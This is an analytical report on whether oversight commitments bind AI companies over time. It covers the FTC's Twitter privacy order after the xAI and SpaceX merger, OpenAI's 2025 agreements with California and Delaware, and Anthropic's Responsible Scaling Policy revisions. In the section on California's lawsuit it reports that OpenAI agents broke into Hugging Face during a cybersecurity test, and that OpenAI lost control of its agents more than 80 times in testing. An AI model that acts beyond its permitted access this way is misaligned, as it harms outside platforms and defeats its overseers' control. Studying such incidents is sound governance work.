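Musk's AI company, xAI, combined with X in March 2025 under a new parent, XAI Holdings. XAI Holdings then merged with SpaceX, his rocket company (Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI*, 2026). The merger took place on 2 February 2026, and SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June (Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*).

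X Corp. calls itself the "Respondent" in its 2026 petition, so it accepts that the order still applies to it. The duties to run a privacy and security programme and have it assessed also cover other businesses, but only those that X Corp. controls and that handle American users' data to run its social network. SpaceX is not a respondent merely because it owns X Corp., nor is xAI merely because it belongs to the same group.

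The order still affects xAI and SpaceX in some ways. Its ban on misleading users covers people who knowingly act together with X Corp., such as a SpaceX manager who has received the order and helps X Corp. break it. X Corp. must also assess the risks before it gives another company access to private data in a new way. If xAI wanted users' private messages, X Corp. would have to do that assessment, but the order would not require xAI to have its own systems assessed.

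The order's definition of private data leaves another gap. Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026) reports that xAI's chatbot, Grok, trains on American users' posts by default. The order excludes information that users intend to make public, so it does little to restrict training on ordinary posts. Its drafters were mainly concerned with phone numbers, passwords and advertising. This is a case of drift, because the text has not changed since 2022 but AI training has made public posts much more valuable to the company.

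### X's argument that Twitter no longer exists

On 15 May 2026 X Corp. asked the FTC to set the order aside, or at least to end it by 31 December. It first argued that the order applied to "a company that no longer exists", citing the new owner, board and name, and the departure of the executives responsible for privacy, security and legal affairs.

The petition describes those executives in one passage as having overseen compliance with the 2011 order, and in another as having overseen the conduct that led to the 2022 complaint. Both descriptions may be true, but the first shows why the argument is dangerous. Losing compliance staff can weaken oversight, and the company is using their departure as a reason to end it.

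X Corp. has a precedent in the FTC's 1995 decision to set aside old orders against National Comics and its distributor after both had become parts of larger companies. It can also argue that keeping the order is unfair because Musk did not run Twitter when it misused the data. But the order protects users, whose phone numbers passed to X along with everything else. Check My Ads, a group that monitors online advertising, also pointed out in its comments that Musk completed the purchase after the order was public. Under *Rufo*, the jail case, a court would probably count that against the company, though the FTC applies its own standard.

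In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), senators warned that X's argument would let any company escape an order by changing its name. Budington (2026), in *X’s FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected*, makes the same point for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. X Corp. changed much more than its name, but a successor clause would be of little use if having a new owner and new managers were enough to end the duties it passes on.

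X Corp.'s other arguments do not depend on the reorganization. The company says European and Californian privacy laws already impose many of the same duties. It also cites a January 2026 finding by a California appeals court that Twitter's privacy policy had disclosed the advertising use. The state's supreme court is now reviewing that case on a narrower question. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that favours light regulation, finds merit in many of X's arguments and sees no good reason for orders to last twenty years by default. Twelve states led by Iowa also support the petition (MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026)).

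X Corp. says compliance has cost it nearly $17 million since 2022 and takes engineers away from AI. Its head of privacy counts $15.6 million in legal and auditing fees and about 13,000 hours of staff time. Over four years, those hours amount to fewer than two full-time employees, which is too little staff time to support the claim about AI.

### Whether the FTC is enforcing the order

The FTC enforced the order vigorously at first. By mid-2023, according to the petition, X Corp. had answered more than 200 demands for information and handed over more than 22,000 documents. The petition gives the same totals for the whole period since the purchase, so either the FTC has asked for very little since mid-2023 or the company's lawyers reused an old count.

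X Corp. thinks some of the early demands went too far. In December 2022 FTC staff asked it to identify every journalist who had received access to internal files, which the company calls an attack on free speech. The FTC had a legitimate reason to ask who could see users' private messages, but demanding journalists' names could also intimidate a publisher. Roque testified that he felt the FTC was trying to influence Ernst & Young's findings before the firm began its work. An overseer that presses an assessor for a particular result makes the assessment less useful, even if the overseer's suspicions are correct.

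By the time of the petition, the government had not sued X Corp. for violating the order, and the company said it had never done so. This is weak evidence that the company complied, because the FTC may not have looked closely. The order required the company to send the FTC only its first assessment. The company keeps later ones and must hand them over within ten days if the FTC asks.

The FTC (2026) took public comments on the petition until 2 July and said it would then vote. The FTC Act gives it 120 days to decide such a request. That period would have ended in September, but by early December there was no report of a vote. The order binds X Corp. unless the commissioners release the company from it.

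It is uncertain whether the FTC's commissioners are willing to keep the order. Five commissioners were in office when the FTC issued it. Only two were in office when X Corp. filed its petition, and neither was among the original five. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its orders and seek to change or end any that unduly burden AI. The FTC has since ended its order against Rytr, an AI writing service. In a case unrelated to AI, it voted 3–0 to drop an order on the oil companies Chevron and Hess, saying that its complaint had failed to allege a violation of antitrust law.

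Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits* reports that the Supreme Court has also ruled that presidents can fire members of independent agencies at will. Musk spent heavily to elect President Trump and worked in his administration. The California Business & Consumer Services Agency (2026) warned that ending the order would look like "another politically motivated pardon". The commissioners may have good reasons to shorten a twenty-year order, but if they decided in Musk's favour, it would be hard to tell whether these ties had influenced them.

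### What a successor clause cannot carry over

Under the clause, X Corp. inherited the duty to run a privacy programme, pay an assessor and answer the FTC's questions. It could not end those duties by announcing a reorganization, the way DeepMind ended its panel. It has had to make its case in public, and its critics have been able to respond.

But staff can resign, and the company then usually loses their knowledge of how a system works or why a safeguard exists. An order can only require the company to replace them. The 2006 agreement with Microsoft went further by keeping a named executive in charge of the late documents unless the court agreed to a change. A similar term could have required Twitter to fill its privacy and security posts within a set time and show the FTC that the new people were qualified. But a rule against replacing managers might have protected people who had done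 the job badly.

The clause also binds only the company. It does not require future commissioners to read an assessment or question a weak one, and they can end the order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2026), and 14 other groups could file comments against the petition, but the order gives them no right to see the assessments or enforce its terms. The next assessment covers the two years to May 2027. If the order is still in force then, X Corp. will have to commission it, but the FTC will receive it only on request.

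## OpenAI: the 2025 agreements with California and Delaware

DeepMind could end its review panel because no outsider had the right to make the company keep it. OpenAI also has a safety committee, but in October 2025 it promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee would keep its powers. In return, the attorneys general did not oppose the company's restructuring.

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it launched a commercial business that the nonprofit controlled and that capped investors' profits. In December 2024 it proposed to have a new for-profit company run that business and leave the nonprofit to fund charitable work in fields such as health and education.

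State attorneys general supervise charities, and Delaware's represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. Delaware's Kathy Jennings and California's Rob Bonta prompted OpenAI to keep its nonprofit in control, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings then decided not to object to the restructuring, which cleared what Fortune (2025) called "a critical regulatory hurdle". The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and it controls a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter also states a public purpose.

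Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the nonprofit's new position with its earlier one. The group, which includes lawyers and a former OpenAI employee, had campaigned against the restructuring. The nonprofit used to manage the whole business, had a right to all profits above the cap and was supposed to govern any future AGI. It now has authority over safety and security decisions, the power to appoint the PBC's directors, and 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time. The December 2024 plan would have left it with none of that authority. The outcome therefore looks better than the plan but worse than the 2019 structure, and an overseer that uses October 2025 as its baseline will not count what the nonprofit had already lost.

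The California Attorney General and OpenAI signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that contains California's terms. Delaware attached nearly the same terms to a statement of no objection, but left out the clauses on keeping OpenAI's headquarters and charitable assets in California.

### Who controls the company

The Foundation controls the PBC through a special class of shares called Class N. Under paragraph 2 of the memorandum, the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them, but as Not For Private Gain points out, the PBC's charter lets shareholders remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation would fill the empty seats, so investors could not install their own candidates, but they could remove a director who kept delaying products.

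The Foundation's own shares make such a vote hard to win. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation holds 26%, removal requires 90% of the remaining shares. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22%, and removal would now require 86% of the rest. At a stake of 15%, it would require 78%. Each round of fundraising makes removal a little easier, but the memorandum does not list fundraising among the events that require notice to the attorney general.

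The memorandum has no end date, and under paragraph 27 it ends only if both sides agree in writing. But paragraphs 2 and 7 apply only while the Foundation holds its Class N shares, and paragraph 2 leaves the decision to give them up "in the control of the NFP [Foundation] Board". The Foundation could therefore end these central protections without the attorney general's consent. It would probably have to notify him first, because giving up the shares looks like a change of control, but the memorandum doesn't expressly treat it as one.

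Paragraph 7 lists what the PBC cannot do without the Foundation's written approval. The PBC needs approval to:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- amend the charter article that states its mission
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create or issue other shares that can vote on electing directors
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that "disproportionately and adversely" affects the Class N holder

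The last item covers changes made "by way of merger or otherwise". This anti-circumvention clause stops the PBC from stripping the Foundation's rights by merging into another company with a different charter.

The exceptions are narrower than the rule but could still matter. The PBC can, without approval, authorize more Class B shares and issue them in acquisitions "or similar" transactions. It can also make a change that weakens every class of shares equally, because that would not hurt the Foundation disproportionately. The rule on asset sales depends on the undefined word "material". If a court considered 10% of the company material, the PBC could sell eight businesses worth 3% each over four years, or 24% in total, without any single sale reaching that level. The Texas commission avoided this problem in the Hunt group's bid for Oncor by also covering a "series of transactions".

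### The mission-only rule

Directors of an ordinary PBC balance its public purpose against its shareholders' interests. Under paragraph 8 of the memorandum, OpenAI's charter must require the PBC's directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues". Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this the most important concession the attorneys general won.

The mission-only rule is in the same charter article as the mission, so the PBC needs the Foundation's approval to amend it. The attorney general has weaker protection, because he gets notice of a change to the mission, and OpenAI could change the rule without changing the mission. Deleting the rule would violate paragraph 8, but narrowing what counts as a safety issue might not, because the memorandum does not define the term and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets it.

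A director could also follow the rule and still approve nearly any release. Lévesque (2026) observes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that leading AI companies all say they want to "benefit humanity". A director may sincerely believe that a fast release serves that aim because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. The rule excludes profit as a reason, but a court would find it hard to tell whether profit or this belief had persuaded the director.

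The Foundation has a financial interest in growth too. It holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could bias the safety committee towards speed. The warrant also gives the Foundation more money for charity if the company succeeds, but that aim, though legitimate, is separate from deciding whether a model is safe.

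### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation's board. Paragraph 9 lets it oversee safety and security in "model development and deployment" at OpenAI and its "controlled affiliates". If a product moved to a sister company, as the invented company's product did, this wording would cover it as long as OpenAI controlled the sister company. The wording might not cover a joint venture that OpenAI did not control.

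The PBC and the Foundation also had to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". The committee's practice before October 2025 is therefore a baseline for that right. But OpenAI has not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority.

Paragraph 11 contains the memorandum's best protection against redefinition. The SSC can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". OpenAI therefore can't reduce this power by raising the thresholds in its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

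The rules on changing the committee's authority are looser. The Foundation must give California "advance notice" of any material change, but the memorandum sets no minimum period, so a day might be enough. For material amendments to the contract, OpenAI only has to send a copy "promptly". Suppose the contract allows ten days for a review. A cut to eight days might not count as material, and neither might later cuts to six and then five, but together they would halve the time. The memorandum has no provision for small changes that add up to a material one.

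Under paragraph 10, the SSC's chair cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings. The chair receives whatever information the board regularly receives, plus any other safety information shared with the board. This prevents the company from briefing its directors without the committee's knowledge. It does not help if managers tell neither the board nor the committee about a problem.

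Paragraph 13 requires the PBC to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and other support it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides. This is stronger than Twitter's order, which required qualified employees but let the company decide how many. But the Foundation has to ask for the support, and its board might not want to argue with a company that most board members also direct.

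### Directors who serve on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board. This overlap lets them learn the company's plans at its meetings and raise concerns before a decision is settled, whereas outsiders may have to wait for a report. But the same people approve a proposal as the PBC's directors and then decide, as the Foundation's directors, whether to block it. Paragraph 21 requires them to take annual training on their separate duties. Not For Private Gain argues that if most of them are loyal to the company first, the Foundation's power over appointments would mainly protect them from investors.

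The two states worded the remedy differently. The Delaware Department of Justice describes a promise that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, would not serve on the PBC's board. Paragraph 14 of California's memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP director" in addition to the chair. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its own board but not the PBC's.

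Christiano's appointment satisfies Delaware's wording. It satisfies California's wording only if "current" means serving at the deadline. If the word means already on the board in October 2025, one of the directors serving then should have left the PBC's board. The first reading is more natural for a promise about the future, and *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, accepts that the appointment met the requirement.

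The clause also sets a number of Foundation-only directors rather than a share of the board. Until July 2026, one of the Foundation's eight directors served only there. In July OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and with Christiano joining only the Foundation's, two of its eleven directors were Foundation-only. If Vélez and Vince had also joined only the Foundation's board, there would have been four. OpenAI could add ten more directors to both boards without breaking paragraph 14, and the two Foundation-only directors would then make up less than a tenth of the Foundation's board.

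Under paragraph 15, most of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's own board decides who qualifies. Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market among the ten who served before Christiano joined. For example, Vélez runs Nubank, Vince runs BNY, and Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, all of which buy OpenAI's services. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, about two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which D'Angelo and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, held shares.

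These ties do not prove that anyone voted for personal gain, and buying ChatGPT subscriptions for a bank is a much weaker conflict than owning shares in a supplier. But Oncor's order barred its disinterested directors from having had material ties to the owners in the previous ten years, while OpenAI's directors can judge for themselves whether one another's ties are material.

### Notice without a veto

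Paragraph 19 requires the Foundation to give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four events:

- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the mission in the PBC's charter
- a charter amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or reduces its Class N rights "in any material respect"
- a move of either headquarters out of California

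Paragraph 20 makes it harder for the company to use up that time. Each notice must contain all the material facts, and an incomplete notice does not count as filed. The attorney general can ask for more information. He can also hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review material transactions that require notice. California would have to pay for an expert to find out whether the SSC had enough staff.

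California's attorney general also has no power to refuse a change himself. He would have 21 days to decide whether it was harmful, and would then have to persuade a judge to stop it. The Texas commission, which had the power to refuse NextEra's bid for Oncor, took 164 days to reject it.

A veto would also have drawbacks. The attorney general, an elected politician, could use it to bargain for things unrelated to the mission. The memorandum's promise to keep OpenAI's headquarters in California shows that this concern is realistic. Requiring only notice also lets the company act quickly on changes that nobody opposes. Limiting notice to "material" changes spares both sides letters about trivial amendments, although small losses can then pass without notice.

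Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, but the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. Its only parties are the attorney general and the Foundation, so the attorney general would probably have to enforce most promises about the PBC through the Foundation. The memorandum covers "any successor committee" to the SSC but has no general successor clause for whoever later takes over the PBC's business. Under paragraph 25, the parties have no other binding understandings, so a reassurance left out of the text creates no duty. If OpenAI gave false information during the review, though, the attorney general might be free to object to the restructuring after all.

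### The committee's record in the first year

The best evidence that the SSC has used its powers is testimony from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought against Altman and the company over its turn away from its nonprofit purpose. At the trial in May 2026, SSC chair Zico Kolter said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. He added that the committee had delayed other models by asking for more data before its final review, and that it had met no pushback.

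This sworn testimony shows that the committee can slow a release, but the public doesn't know which models were involved or what worried the committee. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the delays did it little harm.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain finds this troubling because the agreements also give the Foundation a duty to oversee safety. Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, which it isn't required to do. But a committee that can halt a release needs someone who can examine the company's claims about a model.

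It is unclear who does that work. The Foundation hired its first full-time staff in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. By September it had announced people to run its grants but nobody to support the SSC, and it had no chief executive. PBC employees may be helping the committee under the support agreement, which OpenAI has not published. That would give the committee expertise, but the people providing it would depend for their careers on the company they are checking.

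The table separates what is publicly known from the grades that Not For Private Gain gave in September 2026, shortly before Christiano's appointment.

| Promise | Publicly known | Watchdog's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Mission unchanged (¶3) | No announced change to the mission in either charter | Compliant |
| Mission-only rule (¶8) | The rule is in the PBC's charter; the directors' reasoning is not public | Potentially noncompliant |
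| SSC can halt releases (¶11) | Two formal requests for delay, according to Kolter | Compliant |
| Resources for the Foundation (¶13) | No announced staff for the SSC | Potentially noncompliant |
| Second Foundation-only director (¶14) | Christiano appointed on 9 September | To be determined |
| Majority of independent directors (¶15) | Altman is the only employee on the board; several others have commercial ties | Potentially noncompliant |
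| Annual public report (¶17) | None by early September | To be determined |
| 21 days' notice (¶19) | No known event that required it | Presumed compliant |

A grade of "potentially noncompliant" often reflects missing information rather than a known breach. For instance, the grade on resources is based on two facts: no staff have been announced, and the support agreement is secret. The attorneys general can ask about both at their regular meetings with OpenAI, but the content of those meetings is private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the officials know of a problem and accept it or are unaware of it.

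Around the time of the restructuring, OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings, and *OpenAI Report Card* faults it for removing safety from the mission. The new wording does not appear to break the agreement. Paragraph 3 protects the mission in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, which a tax form does not amend, and the Delaware Department of Justice still described that mission as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology". The change could matter, though, if directors and staff start to treat the shorter version as the real mission.

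Paragraph 3 is also weaker than it looks, because its promise that the Foundation's mission will remain the same "as of the Recapitalization" literally covers only the day the restructuring took effect. Other clauses require the PBC's mission to match the Foundation's and require notice if the PBC's mission changes. Together, these clauses would reveal most later changes to the Foundation's mission. Charity law also limits how a nonprofit can change its purpose.

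OpenAI does not appear to have published its first annual report since September. Paragraph 17 requires reports "at least annually" but gives no date for the first one, so OpenAI could argue that it had until the end of 2026. It also does not specify what a report must contain. Not For Private Gain wants figures on the SSC's funding and staff so that readers can track them from year to year. Those figures would give the public a baseline for judging the committee, but a report could satisfy paragraph 17 by describing only new products and grants.

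### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The models involved were still under development, so a power over releases alone could not have prevented the attack. The SSC also has authority over safety in development, but it would have needed to know about the danger to act. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about earlier warning signs. After the attack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation.

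Not For Private Gain cites the attack as a reason to doubt that the PBC follows the mission-only rule. The evidence is indirect. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that it did not need to be stopped. That may have been a serious mistake, but the memorandum applies the rule to directors, and nothing public shows that a director took part in the decision or put profit first. The incident is better evidence of a limit of the rule than of a breach, because employees make many of the choices that determine whether a test is safe.

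California Attorney General Bonta sued on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the PBC as defendants. It relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and its introduction does not mention the memorandum. Bonta could use OpenAI's promises as evidence later in the case, but the claims, as the introduction describes them, do not require proof that OpenAI broke those promises.

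He had practical reasons to choose those laws. The memorandum has no fixed penalty, and a claim under it could become a dispute over the meaning of words such as "effective" and "material". Under the unfair competition law, he can seek civil penalties for misleading the public about safety. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), he also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. If the case ends in a consent decree, California could gain powers it did not obtain in 2025 and a stronger way to enforce them.

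If the complaint's allegations are true, the attorney general's meetings with OpenAI under the memorandum did not give him the information he needed. Paragraph 18 requires OpenAI's leaders to be available for regular meetings and to provide "timely information" about its operations. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. The complaint also says the company told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

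OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, published detailed reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. The company did publish technical and independent reports in August, which supports part of his answer, but a published report may leave out information that an investigator asked for.

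### Time limits and gradual change

An overseer that waits for a clear pattern may run out of time to sue. Musk sued in 2024, five years after OpenAI launched its commercial business, and a delay that long lets a defendant argue that the claim is too late. The memorandum sets no deadline for suing, but California usually allows four years to sue over a written contract.

Suppose OpenAI narrows the SSC's contract once a year for ten years, and each change does 3 units of harm. If the limitations period runs separately for each change, an attorney general who sues in the tenth year can challenge only about four of them and undo 12 of the 30 units of harm. A notice clause helps him spot each change sooner, but it also gives the company proof of when he learned of it.

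The memorandum's continuing promises would help him. OpenAI must keep an effective approval right in place, so he could argue that the company breaks its promise every day the right is missing. This argument works best if the right has plainly disappeared. If it has only become slower or narrower, he first has to show how much of it is gone.

### What a public share offering could change

In June 2026, OpenAI confidentially filed for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. It had not decided on the timing, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). In August, its finance chief told employees that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

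A public offering does not automatically trigger California's notice clause. If the Foundation keeps its Class N shares and their rights, selling ordinary shares to the public probably isn't a change of control. The effect of other steps depends on how OpenAI designs the offering.

| Step | Foundation's written approval | 21 days' notice to California |
|---|---|---|
| Sell new shares that cannot vote on electing directors | Not required | Not required |
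| Sell new shares that can vote on electing directors | Probably required | Only if a charter amendment also reduces Class N rights |
| Amend the charter to reduce Class N rights | Required if the Foundation suffers disproportionately | Required if the reduction is material |
| Rewrite the governance guidelines for a stock exchange | Required | Not required |
| Foundation gives up its Class N shares | The Foundation's own decision | Probably required, as a change of control |

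The slower effects of an offering may matter more than any single step. New shares would dilute the Foundation's stake and make it easier for investors to remove directors. Public shareholders would also see the share price react to every delay. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gives a valuation of $852 billion, so a 2% fall would cost shareholders about $17 billion. The mission-only rule forbids the PBC's directors to weigh that loss in a safety decision, but they would still know about it.

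An offering could also strengthen oversight. OpenAI would have to tell investors about its share classes, conflicts of interest and main risks, and could face lawsuits if it misled them. These disclosures might reveal more about the SSC's contract than the memorandum has so far. Ten state attorneys general have also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share offerings, to examine Altman's business dealings, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

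Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will survive the offering. According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI wants Bonta to go further and revisit the memorandum before the offering. He cannot rewrite it alone, because it binds him as well as the Foundation. But OpenAI has a reason to negotiate before it sells shares, since investors will want to know whether California might later challenge the company's structure.

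## Safety policies and evaluator access that AI companies can change themselves

OpenAI needs the agreement of California's attorney general to change its 2025 memorandum, but not to change its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is too dangerous to release or to keep developing. OpenAI's management can amend that policy, and Anthropic's board can amend a similar one, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Both companies have also let outside evaluators check their work, on terms the companies accepted voluntarily.

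A company that amends its own policy by the proper procedure has not broken it, but outsiders can still judge whether it had good reasons for the change and how much of the original promise is left.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the RSP as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the one below. The table draws mainly on the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be the current version.

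| Version | Added or tightened | Loosened or removed | Anthropic's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | Six months between full assessments instead of three; early signs of self-replication lead to more tests instead of automatic safeguards; fewer fixed rules on testing and security | Frequent tests crowded out better ones, and specific methods went out of date |
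| 2.1 (March 2025) | A further threshold for weapons; two separate thresholds for AI research | The promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | None | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main dangers lie elsewhere |
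| 3.0 (February 2026) | Regular risk reports, a public roadmap of safety goals and some outside review | The promise to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever rivals do | If careful companies pause alone, careless ones set the pace |
| 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | More powers for an outside trust; disclosure of each redaction | Fewer employees must receive fully unredacted reports; several reviewers can each see only part of a report | Some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company |

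The longer gap between assessments plausibly reflects what Anthropic learned from experience. If a team spends most of each quarter repeating old tests, it has little time to devise tests for new dangers. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* attributes version 2.0 to a year of experience and to practices in other high-risk industries. But nobody outside Anthropic could check whether the tests became more thorough as they became less frequent.

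Version 2.2 is harder to defend because of its timing. Anthropic dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop sophisticated insiders. The old wording had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days after the change, Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that a terrorist was more likely to trick a public model into helping than to obtain a stolen copy. That may be right, but a company that relaxes a standard just before having to meet it gives outsiders reason to suspect that it could not have met the old one.

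### The 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 replaced the central promise of 2023. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit to following" the industry standards on its own. For instance, it recommends that once AI can automate AI research, no insider, including the company's chief executive, should be able to use a model to cause a catastrophe. That recommendation is much stricter than the insider rule it relaxed in 2025, but Anthropic does not promise to meet it unless competitors do something similar.

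Anthropic still makes some firm promises that depend on its position relative to competitors. One is to delay development if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and Anthropic makes that judgement itself.

The change has a serious reason behind it. A promise to pause helps the public only if pausing reduces the total danger, and a rival with weaker safeguards might take the customers and researchers of the company that paused. But Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen". Under *Rufo*, a forecast would be weak grounds for changing a consent decree, whereas Anthropic needed only its board's agreement to make this change.

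The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is an insider's defense of the rewrite. Its writer helped the evaluation nonprofit METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, partly as a "forcing function". If a company cannot train a powerful model without certain protections, its staff will hurry to build them. This pressure disappears if the company expects to change the rule when the protections are late. Anthropic tries to preserve some of the pressure through the roadmap, promising to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because the company missed it.

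GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment, welcomes the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. It raises the concern that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies, but on balance it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. This is a fair defence of announcing the change openly, although people who relied on the old promise still lose it.

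The history therefore includes both learning and a loss of commitment. The largest loss came in a single, well-publicized step, when Anthropic gave up the 2023 promise, a change Mahoney and Thelen would call displacement. Gradual erosion is a greater risk in the smaller revisions since then, especially those that affect a definition on which several duties depend.

The best example is the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic revised in versions 3.1 and 3.4 and admits has "proven difficult to operationalize". A company can cross it by building models that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI research roughly doubles the overall pace of progress. Suppose capabilities once improved by 10 units a year without AI's help, but would now improve by only 4 without AI tools and 10 with them. The tools have made progress 2.5 times as fast as it would otherwise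 be, but this does not count as crossing the threshold because the pace is no higher than before.

Anthropic's explanation is sensible, since the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration and a steady pace may well stay steady. But the same definition determines when Anthropic must obtain outside review of a heavily redacted report and when its strongest promises about competitors apply, so narrowing the definition can postpone all of these duties.

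The rule on sharing reports has a smaller weakness. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to give the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Because this minimum is fixed, it would fall from 5% of staff at a company of 4,000 people to 2% at 10,000. Other staff still get a lightly redacted version, so the loss is limited.

Anthropic's public list of changes is a better record than most overseers in the earlier cases had, but each entry compares a version only with the one before, so readers have to work out for themselves what remains of the 2023 policy. The entry for version 2.0 is more than a page long, while the entry for version 3.0, a much larger rewrite, has only two sentences and a link to a separate explanation, Anthropic (2026).

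### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can prevent

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the trustees' main power, which is to elect some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority, through a special class of shares. The trustees cannot veto a weaker RSP, but they could replace directors who approved one.

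Version 3.2 of the RSP let the Trust order an outside review of a risk report and gave it approval over Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The Trust and the board must also both approve any risk report that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models impose much of the risk anyway. This is a useful check on the reasoning behind version 3.0. But since these powers come from that policy, the board could remove them after consulting the trustees.

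The Trust's right to elect directors is more secure because it does not depend on the RSP. But Anthropic's 2023 account described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as the Trust gained power over the board. Anthropic presented the Trust as an experiment, so it is reasonable to have a way to repair it if it was badly designed. But the account did not give the percentages, so readers could not tell how much stockholder support a change would need.

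Electing new directors is also a drastic response to a small change. If the board cut the number of employees who see a full report from 200 to 150, the trustees would be very unlikely to replace a director over it. They would face the same problem as an overseer for whom the burden of every challenge outweighs the harm it prevents.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

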